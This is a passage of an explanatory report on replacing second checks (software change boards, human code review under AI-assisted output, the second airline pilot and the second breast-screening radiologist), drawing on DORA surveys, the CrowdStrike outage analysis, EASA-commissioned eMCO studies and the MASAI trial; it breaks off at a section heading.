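Michigan returned fraud decisions to people earlier, and since August 2015 only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings. The agency wrote this and other reforms into a legal agreement with claimants in 2017. It kept MiDAS to help identify suspicious cases. By the end of its review in August 2017, it had examined more than 62,000 cases, reversed about 44,000 and begun refunding US$20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017).

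The restored check did not end the complaints. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he was still getting calls every day about similar problems. Staff also had a backlog of investigations after claims surged from early 2020 during the pandemic. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, state auditors found that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made the payments connected with nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were no doubt fraudulent, but honest claimants who had avoided a false finding of fraud were still waiting for their money.

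## Replacing approval boards for software changes

After Michigan's agency put its staff back in charge of fraud findings, it built up a huge backlog of investigations. Many software departments have a similar queue for their change advisory board, a committee that must approve a change before it reaches customers. Its members are usually managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. Many companies have replaced the board with review by a colleague, automated tests and gradual release. They have good reasons to do this for everyday changes, although the research is weaker than supporters of the switch suggest. These checks also catch problems only in changes that go through them.

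### What a board can stop

Boards try to catch mistakes, poor code and fraudulent changes, according to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software. Many regulators insist on some approval because of the risk of fraud. A bank programmer who could both write and release a change might divert payments to her own account. Rules on segregation of duties, such as the security standard for card payments, therefore require someone other than the author to approve each change. A board can also notice that two teams plan to alter the same database on the same night.

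Board members from outside the team may know little about the code, and they rarely reject a change. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reviewed about a million changes. It reported, in a passage that sysdesign-wiki quotes, that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw and that some boards rejected nothing in 2019. A board that approves 90% of changes could still be stopping most of the bad ones, but one that rejects nothing can help only in other ways, such as by making programmers prepare more carefully.

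### What DORA found in 2019

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people who work with software about the main application they worked on. It then sorted respondents into four groups by speed and reliability. The table shows typical answers from the best and worst groups.

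| | Elite performers (20%) | Low performers (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Every one to six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Under a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | A week to a month |
| Share of changes that harm the service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. Its data instead supported the theory that extra approvals slow delivery, so teams save up their changes and release them in large batches that fail more often.

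This effect could be large. If each change has a 2% chance of breaking something, a release with one change fails 2% of the time, and a release with 30 changes fails about 45% of the time, even though the programmers are just as careful. That is close to the rate in the worst group. When the larger release fails, the team must also work out which of the 30 changes caused the trouble.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it appears. DORA defined its groups partly by speed, and approval takes time, so a board would count against a team even if it made the software safer. The result for failed changes is more relevant to safety, but it relies on people's own estimates. DORA's 3% margin of error accounts for sample size but not for faulty memories.

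A single survey also cannot show whether the board or the failures came first. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies set up a board after a series of failed releases, and DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to trouble by adding approvals. If boards mostly go to teams with problems, a team with a board could have as many failures as a team without one, even if the board prevents some. DORA also found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. It blamed this partly on heavy approval processes and partly on systems so entangled that one change easily breaks another. Large organisations tend to have both, so the effect of the board alone is hard to isolate.

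The researchers' 2018 book, *Accelerate*, had gone further, calling external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). Their surveys had linked external approval to slower delivery and found no correlation with the share of failed changes. That suggests boards aren't worth the delay, but it hardly shows that a bank would be better off with no approval of any kind.

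Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a separate survey, supports a narrower conclusion. Sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not associated with better availability or fewer failures, but effective change management in general was associated with much better availability. Neither survey provides much evidence about boards that review only the few most dangerous changes. A later section discusses that arrangement under risk tiers.

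### How the usual substitute works

DORA recommends moving approval into the team and automating much of the rest. The full sequence usually runs as follows:

1. A colleague reads the change and approves it. The system that stores the code records who wrote it and who approved it.
2. Automated tests run the changed program and compare the results with what the programmers expect. They can also enforce limits, for example by refusing a change that would raise computing costs above a set amount.
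3. The company releases the change to a few machines.
4. Monitoring software watches those machines for crashes, errors and slow responses. If all is well, the company releases the change to larger and larger groups.
5. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back, which means putting the previous version in place again.

Review and testing are meant to catch faults before release, while gradual release lets faults reach some users but limits how many. Gradual release is less likely to catch rare faults. A change that crashes every machine will show up on the first one. If it crashes one machine in 10,000, a first group of 100 machines has only a 1% chance of revealing it, and the company would need a group of about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

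| What the board did | What takes over | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caught mistakes | Colleague, tests, gradual release | Faults that take months to show |
| Prevented fraud by one person | Colleague's recorded approval | Two people collude, or the colleague approves without reading |
| Prevented clashes between teams | Tests and gradual release, in part | Nobody tells the other team |
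| Kept a record | Code storage system | Little, if every change goes through it |
| Decided whether a risk was worth taking | Nothing | A programmer makes a decision that belongs to management |

DORA would keep the board for the last of these functions and for coordination. The board's members would help teams improve their methods and would settle questions such as whether to launch on time despite a business risk, but would stop approving individual changes.

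Monitoring and rollback also do little against a fault that looks like normal operation. The Horizon bug that hid a shortfall from the branch didn't crash any machines, so a gradual release could have reached every post office without setting off an alarm. A rollback restores the old program, but it doesn't bring back deleted records or recover leaked data.

### How one CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers

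CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (the usual estimate is about 8.5 million).

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program went through long internal testing and then Microsoft certification. Between versions, the company sent small files listing suspicious behaviour for the program to detect, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these files are "configuration data" and not code. The company did not release them in stages. It does not fully explain why, but the files were meant to be released quickly, and they probably seemed less dangerous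 than a new program. The certification tests used whichever files were current at the time, so they did not cover files written later.

The fault had been there since February, when CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. The file defining this type specified 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then never looked for a value to compare. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had something other than a wildcard in field 21. The program read past the end of its list of values and tried to use what it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

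Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with 12 fixed cases | Every rule had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule matched any value |
| Earlier rules sent to customers | They also had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Validator that examined the new rules | It assumed that the program would supply 21 values |

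The first three checks were not very independent of each other. They all left field 21 open, so a hundred more tests of the same kind would also have missed the fault. The successful earlier releases may even have made things worse by giving CrowdStrike months of apparent evidence that the new type worked. The validator did examine a rule with something specific in field 21, but it only checked the rule against the definition, not against the number of values the program really supplied.

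Many machines failed because the file went out without a staged release and the fault occurred under ordinary conditions. A computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of communication between programs. Falcon runs partly inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where one bad memory access stops the whole computer. It also loads early during startup, so a restarted machine could soon crash again.

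Rollback was also a poor safeguard, because a computer that keeps crashing cannot reliably download a corrected file. Ten days after the faulty release, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. Releasing the file first to 1% of the affected computers would still have been a serious failure, crashing about 85,000 of them. Testing it on a few hundred of CrowdStrike's own machines would very likely have revealed the fault before any customer received the file.

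CrowdStrike made several changes in the following weeks. On 25 July it added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. By 27 July it was using another check that compares the number of fields with the number of values when engineers build the program. New automated tests put something specific in every field, and the company now tests each new rule, not only the first of its type. It planned to correct the validator by 19 August. New rules now go to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait after each stage. Customers can choose when and where to accept them. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code.

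Staging leaves customers who are waiting for a new rule exposed to the attack it would detect. However, a short first stage would have been enough to catch this fault, and an urgent rule can move through the stages faster than a routine one.

An approval board probably would not have stopped the July update, because its members would have seen two small rules of an established type that had passed validation. They might have done more good by asking, months earlier, why one class of update went to customers without a staged rollout. DORA recommends that boards take up this kind of question.

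### What happened to review when output doubled

The board's replacement relies heavily on a colleague reading the code, and AI has made that harder by producing much more code. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and found that those who used and trusted AI more reported both faster delivery and more instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned repairs. A year earlier, DORA had also linked AI to more instability, but with slower delivery. Google Cloud argues that a larger volume of changes causes instability where a company lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. Like the 2019 survey, the report is weakened by its reliance on people's own impressions.

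*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to track 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes that programmers submit for review) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

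| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a person commented in review | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of this human review had probably become a formality, since reviewers who read everything as carefully as before would be expected to comment more as their workload grew. But the AI reviewer may already have raised the same points, and a silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself.

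Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. If the AI reviewers had been useless, the loss of so much human attention should have led to more reverts or bug fixes.

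A steady revert rate can still accompany considerable harm. Customers are affected by the number of failures, and if output doubles while the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverts doubles too. At this company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, while pull requests per developer rose by 80%. A revert also happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change instead of writing a correction. Undiscovered security holes produce no reverts, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Bug fixes per developer rose by about 160%, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

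Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses records from many organisations, is gloomier. It finds that the volume of work is up, quality is down and the gap is growing. Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a problem. But the company that He and colleagues studied was unusually well prepared for AI, and other companies may well have had a harder time.

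### How many bugs automated reviewers catch

The share of bugs an AI reviewer catches shows more directly than revert rates whether it can replace a person. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from 98 public software projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed, without mentioning that there was a bug. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of about $3. A model released five months earlier identified 47.7%, so such figures soon go out of date.

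Human reviewers had caught 50% of the same bugs, but this is not a fair measure of their skill because the researchers deliberately chose half of the bugs from those that people had found before release and half from those that people had missed. Together, the humans and the AI caught 82.1%, which is a more useful figure. The AI found 64.2% of the bugs that the humans had missed, which added 32.1 percentage points to the humans' 50%.

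The AI was more likely to miss a bug if the human reviewers had missed it too. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people caught, but just under two-thirds of the ones they missed. If the two had failed independently, about 14% of the bugs would have got past both, but 17.9% did. Still, the AI is very useful as a second reviewer, because it catches most of the bugs that people miss.

A company may not get the full 82.1%, because the human reviewers in these projects worked without seeing the AI's comments. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews shifted their attention towards the issues the AI had raised. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

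The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes meant to fix another bug, and on faults that nobody could see without knowing the rest of the system. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private collections of code, where such faults were more common. Some accepted a misleading description of what the change did. People were much better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. A company that cannot review everything by hand could therefore reserve its human reviewers for large changes and for code that takes local knowledge to review.

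The benchmark does not show how well AI review works when AI also writes the code. The code changes in it date back to 2015, so people must have written many of them. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author may tend to overlook the author's mistakes, as programmers with similar training overlook each other's.

Human review also spreads knowledge of the code, so that somebody can repair it when it fails. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer on work from automated accounts. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain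 them without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain a piece, work on that part would stop until somebody could.

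## Taking a crew member out of the airliner cockpit

An airliner's crew can't return a flight to an earlier state the way a software company can often undo a bad change within minutes. It therefore matters a great deal that somebody else in the cockpit may notice a mistake. Airlines have already removed one such person, the flight engineer, with no visible harm to safety. Manufacturers now want to let one of the two remaining pilots sleep while the other flies alone. In June 2025 a study for the European regulator concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

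### What happened to the flight engineer

Large airliners of the 1960s usually carried a third cockpit crew member, the flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots at a panel of dials and switches. The engineer moved fuel between tanks, watched the engines, and ran the electrical, hydraulic and air-pressure systems. If something failed, the engineer diagnosed it and worked through the remedy while the pilots flew.

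By about 1980 computers could do most of the flight engineer's work. On new aircraft such as the Boeing 767, the systems were largely automatic, and a screen showed the pilots any fault. Smaller jets, including the 737, already flew with two pilots. The main American pilots' union still wanted a third person in the new cockpits, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. It concluded in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new airliners safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. Two-person crews then became standard.

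Fatal accidents per flight have become much rarer since then, so two pilots can clearly fly large airliners with very little risk. The accident record can't show the effect of removing the engineer alone, because over the same decades airlines also gained more reliable engines, alarms for high ground and nearby aircraft, and better teamwork training. These improvements could have hidden a small loss of safety.

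A third crew member did not guarantee an independent check. In 1972, all three cockpit crew members of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a faulty indicator light while the aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people.

One early accident did come partly from a task that the airline had not clearly reassigned. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 with broken fuel gauges ran out of fuel in flight because the people calculating its fuel by hand had confused pounds with kilograms. The pilots glided to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived. On older aircraft the flight engineer had been responsible for the fuel calculation, and a Canadian inquiry found that the airline had not clearly given the job to anyone else.

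### The plan to let one pilot sleep

European rules require two pilots at the controls of any passenger jet. On the longest flights, airlines therefore carry a third pilot, and sometimes a fourth, so the pilots can take turns sleeping. Under the manufacturers' proposal, known as extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), these flights would carry only two pilots. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one could sleep while the other flew alone. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would have only one pilot on board.

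The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires that flying this way be at least as safe as flying with two pilots is today. It commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether that requirement could be met. The group reported its main findings in Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

In the version they examined, the second pilot is off duty for up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up, recover and hear what has happened. The autopilot must be on throughout, and the lone pilot calls the other back if a serious fault or a difficult decision comes up.

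The best argument for the plan is that regulators already allow something similar. A tired pilot may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other pilot flies. But this totals at most 65 minutes, well under half the proposed period. Controlled rest is also meant for unexpected tiredness, whereas the new plan would schedule solo flying routinely.

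Manufacturers wanted to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, but Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit because they assumed that regulators would not extend the hours a two-pilot crew may work. Airlines would pay for new equipment and training and presumably still need extra pilots on the longest routes.

### Listing the second pilot's tasks

Two years before the final report, the researchers drew up the kind of list that might have helped Air Canada. Roelen (2023), in *Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs*, describes 26 situations that can arise in cruise. They fall under four headings:

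- coordinating with each other, the cabin and people on the ground;
- correcting momentary deviations in speed, height or direction;
- changing the planned route, for example around a storm;
- dealing with emergencies such as a fire or a sick pilot.

Roelen breaks each situation into steps, with tables showing what each of two pilots does at each step and what the lone pilot, the resting pilot and the aircraft would have to do instead. The tables also show new work, because a crew that splits up needs one briefing before the rest period and another after it.

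Roelen planned to give each step a probability and calculate how often each situation would end badly, but the final report mostly compares the situations in words. Some of the necessary figures don't exist. For example, nobody systematically records how often pilots become partly unfit during a flight.

Cross-checking, in which each pilot watches what the other does and questions anything odd, came up in many of the 26 situations. It is easy to overlook in a list of tasks because on most flights it produces nothing to record.

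### Two emergencies in an A350 simulator

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each run the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong.

Each crew faced two emergencies. On a flight to Buenos Aires, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. On a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system failed while the pilot was alone, and a second failed just as the captain sat down again.

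One pilot, still alone, decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. He realised his mistake only when he explained the decision to the captain, who had returned, and they went to Faro instead. The error would have delayed them by a few minutes, but it could have been more serious if he had discovered it while coming in to land. Having to explain the plan to somebody was apparently enough to reveal the mistake, and the captain didn't need any special knowledge to help.

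But two pilots can miss the same notice. In another crew, the captain had returned early, and he also chose Lisbon at first without noticing that it had closed.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and recover. The crew later changed the destination in four of those eight. These changes don't establish a high rate of error, because a different choice isn't always a correction. Ordinary crews may also change their minds often, and no crews flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout for comparison.

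Seconds after the first hydraulic failure, a lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot, then switched it back on when an alarm sounded. An automatic check could probably have caught the Lisbon error too, since the closure was already in an official notice. Several pilots suggested a system that would recommend airports based on the weather and the condition of the aircraft.

The experiment also exposed two weaknesses in the plan to call the other pilot back. One was that the lone pilot may delay the call. When a passenger fell ill, four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, but five waited until a diversion was unavoidable. Pilots said they would feel pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason, especially a captain. If airlines used the rest periods to schedule longer flights, waking the captain could also put the crew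 over its permitted hours and force it to land early.

The other weakness was the waiting time. The procedure barred returning captains from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after the call, in case they were groggy from sleep. Captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs, but they had only been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they knew they were fit to help. A captain who had been asleep might be more willing to wait. However, Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own grogginess badly and expect pilots to ignore a fixed waiting time in an emergency, so the rule could easily fail to keep groggy captains out of decisions.

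### What happened when pilots really slept

A second experiment, in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, did involve sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) hoped to test ten crews twice each but recruited only five, who came once each (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*).

The pilots arrived at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. At half past six, each first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit while the captain flew alone. Three captains had to wake their first officers after about 67 minutes because their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and had the same fire 40 minutes after it ended.

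| Average minutes from the start of the fire | Both pilots long awake (2 crews) | One pilot just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Released the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cleared the warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent actions took about the same time in both groups. Clearing the warning took much longer after a sudden awakening, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues do not regard this step as urgent.

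These times are encouraging, but they come from a well-rehearsed drill, and the captain was awake throughout. They are weak evidence of whether a pilot who has just woken can choose well among three bad airports. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so the captain handled the fire alone and did both pilots' tasks. With so few crews, one case in three is compatible with a true rate of unfitness from about 1% to 91%.

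Fatigue in the pilot who stayed awake was also a concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and according to Zon and Roelen, several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The experiment probably exaggerated this, since the pilots had slept badly and could not have coffee. But a pilot flying alone at night would lack the most natural remedy, somebody to talk to. One captain's fatigue eased once his colleague was back on duty.

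### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

If the lone pilot faints or falls asleep, someone or something has to notice and wake the other pilot. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds, and between 30 seconds and four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly unwell. They took this as the standard for any substitute for the second pilot.

None of the devices considered matched a colleague's ability to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. Cameras can measure how often and how long a pilot's eyes close, but glasses and changing light may confuse them. Electrodes are more intrusive, and pilots would probably refuse to wear them. A button that the pilot must press every few minutes, as on some trains, would detect a pilot who had collapsed but could miss one who was confused. A colleague can notice sweating, a change of colour or a strange answer,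 and then ask about it.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as long as a second pilot takes to notice. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Sudden medical emergencies are rare. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, which would mean about one in every 900,000 solo periods of two and a half hours. Subtler trouble seems to be far more common. In a survey of European pilots that used about 6,300 responses, pilots recalled noticing that a colleague was subtly unfit about twice per 1,000 flight hours, according to *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). At that rate, it would happen in about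 one in every 200 solo periods.

The survey figure relies on memory, and the questionnaire did not define "subtle", so many of these cases were probably plain tiredness. Even if the figure is ten times too high, a monitoring system would mostly have to detect drowsy or muddled pilots, which is what the devices do worst.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also quote American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airlines, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. This is a strong argument against having only one pilot on board, but a weaker one against letting one of two pilots sleep, since the sleeping pilot could still wake and land the aircraft, and modern autopilots can keep it steady in the meantime.

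### How long the other pilot needs

A pilot who wakes suddenly may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, though the effect fades over that time, according to earlier research that Zon and Roelen reviewed. If one pilot collapsed while the other slept, and cabin crew took seven and a half minutes to notice, more than 40 minutes could pass before the aircraft had a fully alert pilot again. The autopilot would be flying throughout, so the danger is that a second problem arises before the woken pilot is fully alert.

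A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves far less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask, which Zon and Roelen doubt is realistic. Pilots who sleep on long flights today face the same problem, but two colleagues stay at the controls. Under the proposal only one would, and the aircraft is supposed to start descending automatically.

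The lone pilot would also have to stay buckled up in case of turbulence. Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, and a solo period could last two and a half hours. Waking the other pilot early would let the lone pilot use the toilet but leave a groggy pilot in charge.

| What a second pilot does | Possible substitute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notices mistakes | Automatic cross-checks | They cover only predictable tasks |
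| Notices that a colleague is unfit | Cameras, a button, visits by cabin crew | Slower or less accurate than a colleague |
| Takes over at once | Autopilot, until the sleeper recovers | Recovery may take up to 35 minutes |
| Shares the work in an emergency | More automation | Manufacturers gave few details |
| Lets the other leave the seat | None | Solo periods may be too long |

### What "not demonstrated" means

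Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that solo cruising would cause more accidents, and experiments of this size could not have shown whether it would. Even if none of 18 simulator runs ended in a crash, the true crash rate in such emergencies could still be 15%. Fatal accidents are also too rare for airlines to readily run a randomised trial, as hospitals have done for AI in breast screening.

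The researchers were also assessing equipment they had not seen. Manufacturers told them that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not how the system would work or what it could detect. The manufacturers gave no details of the systems meant to help a returning pilot catch up, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. A regulator can't give a company credit for a safeguard that nobody outside it has examined, even though companies have commercial reasons for keeping unfinished designs private.

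The study's only objection to the catching-up systems was a lack of information, which manufacturers could supply. It also found no adequate substitute for pilot monitoring and cross-checking. This is a more serious objection to the plan, though better technology may eventually answer it.

A defender of the plan could say the comparison was too strict, because EASA's condition concerns the overall level of safety. Solo cruising might be worse in some emergencies and still meet that condition if it prevented enough accidents elsewhere. For example, pilots who had slept for two hours might land more safely. Zon and Roelen say they can't tell from their study whether pilots would be better rested.

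New cockpit technology might also prevent accidents, but this is a weaker argument for removing a pilot, because airlines could install the same technology and keep both pilots awake. To show fairly that the second pilot is unnecessary, manufacturers would have to compare one pilot using the new equipment with two pilots using it.

### The unions, the manufacturers and EASA

Pilots' organisations oppose the plan. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that safety tends to suffer when economic gain, or even innovation, becomes the main goal. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the international pilots' federation IFALPA as saying that its concerns were "now supported by science". It also called the outcome "not a final verdict", which is fair.

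Specialists in aviation medicine have similar worries. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-pilot cockpit as one of the main protections against risk. The paper is not fully independent of the EASA study, because Ries Simons worked on both.

Pilots have jobs at stake, but their case is stronger than the one an American union made before 1981 for keeping a third crew member. Removing the flight engineer still left two pilots to check each other. If one of them is asleep, nobody else in the cockpit can check the other.

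Manufacturers argue that advanced systems, new procedures and training can together make up for the absent pilot, and that the crew can return to two-pilot flying at almost any time. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the pilots' organisations all joined the group that advised the researchers (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). Manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but they also know more than anyone else about what their future cockpits could do, which makes the missing details especially frustrating.

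In *Daily Memo*, a column in the trade magazine Aviation Week, Dubois saw a "change of heart" at EASA. But the agency says it expected the result, because it had always thought that cockpits would need to change first.

The two-pilot rule remains in place. EASA now focuses its rule-making on what it calls the smart cockpit, with systems that reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and detect incapacitation. Airlines would use these systems with both pilots on duty, and EASA will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves effective under those conditions. This order is sensible because a monitoring system that misses a drowsy pilot will do little harm while a colleague is in the next seat. Airlines could also record whether the system or the colleague detected the problem first.

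## Replacing a second radiologist with AI in breast screening

Breast cancer is common enough for researchers to test removing a second check in a trial, whereas fatal airliner crashes are too rare for a trial to compare one pilot with two. In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings stayed within the limit the researchers had set. But a radiologist still read every image. A colonoscopy study also suggests that doctors who get used to AI may become worse at spotting disease without it.

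### What a second reading catches

Screening in the Swedish programme finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women. The signs can be faint, and a radiologist who has just read a hundred normal images may overlook them. European guidelines therefore recommend that a second radiologist read the images. In difficult cases, two radiologists confer and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

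Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis of earlier research in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,270 second readings, or about 45 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. That may well be worth the money, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that demand is also growing, because guidelines now recommend screening for some younger and older women.

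Double reading can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how disagreements between readers are handled. Lång and colleagues warn that it may produce more of them, while *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* says it reduces recalls. If either reader can recall a woman without the other's agreement, two readers will recall more healthy women than one, but if colleagues have to settle each disagreement, the number may fall.

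Despite double reading, German screening found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the others were probably invisible at the time. But when researchers re-examine the last mammograms of women who were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of cases.

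In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. That makes the two readings less independent than in Germany, so the trial may have compared AI with a weaker form of double reading.

### How the trial worked

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran from April 2021 to December 2022 at four screening sites. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the procedure was as follows:

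1. A program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then switched on marks showing where the program had found something suspicious.
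4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. Their instructions were to recall anyone in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms.
5. If the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images in the usual way.

The researchers showed radiologists the program's scores in the hope that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms over low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the program placed 490 in the highest category, and the radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer.

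Lång and colleagues also planned an early safety check, when they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 with double reading, so they continued.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, over the whole trial, radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). At 50 readings an hour, this saves about 970 hours, or roughly six months of one radiologist's work. The saving in money is less certain, because hospitals have to pay for the AI.

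### Why finding more cancers is not enough

Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group with double reading. A method could find many more cancers without protecting anybody better, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes the woman to treatment she doesn't need.

Interval cancers are a better measure of protection. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. They also include cancers that both readers overlooked, so counting them helps show what the check missed. The count may also include fast-growing cancers that were invisible or absent on the day of the mammogram, but random assignment should give both groups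 about the same number of those.

Researchers have to wait two years to count interval cancers, and they need a very large trial because these cancers are rare. Most studies of AI in screening therefore report only the cancers found at screening.

### What the trial had to show

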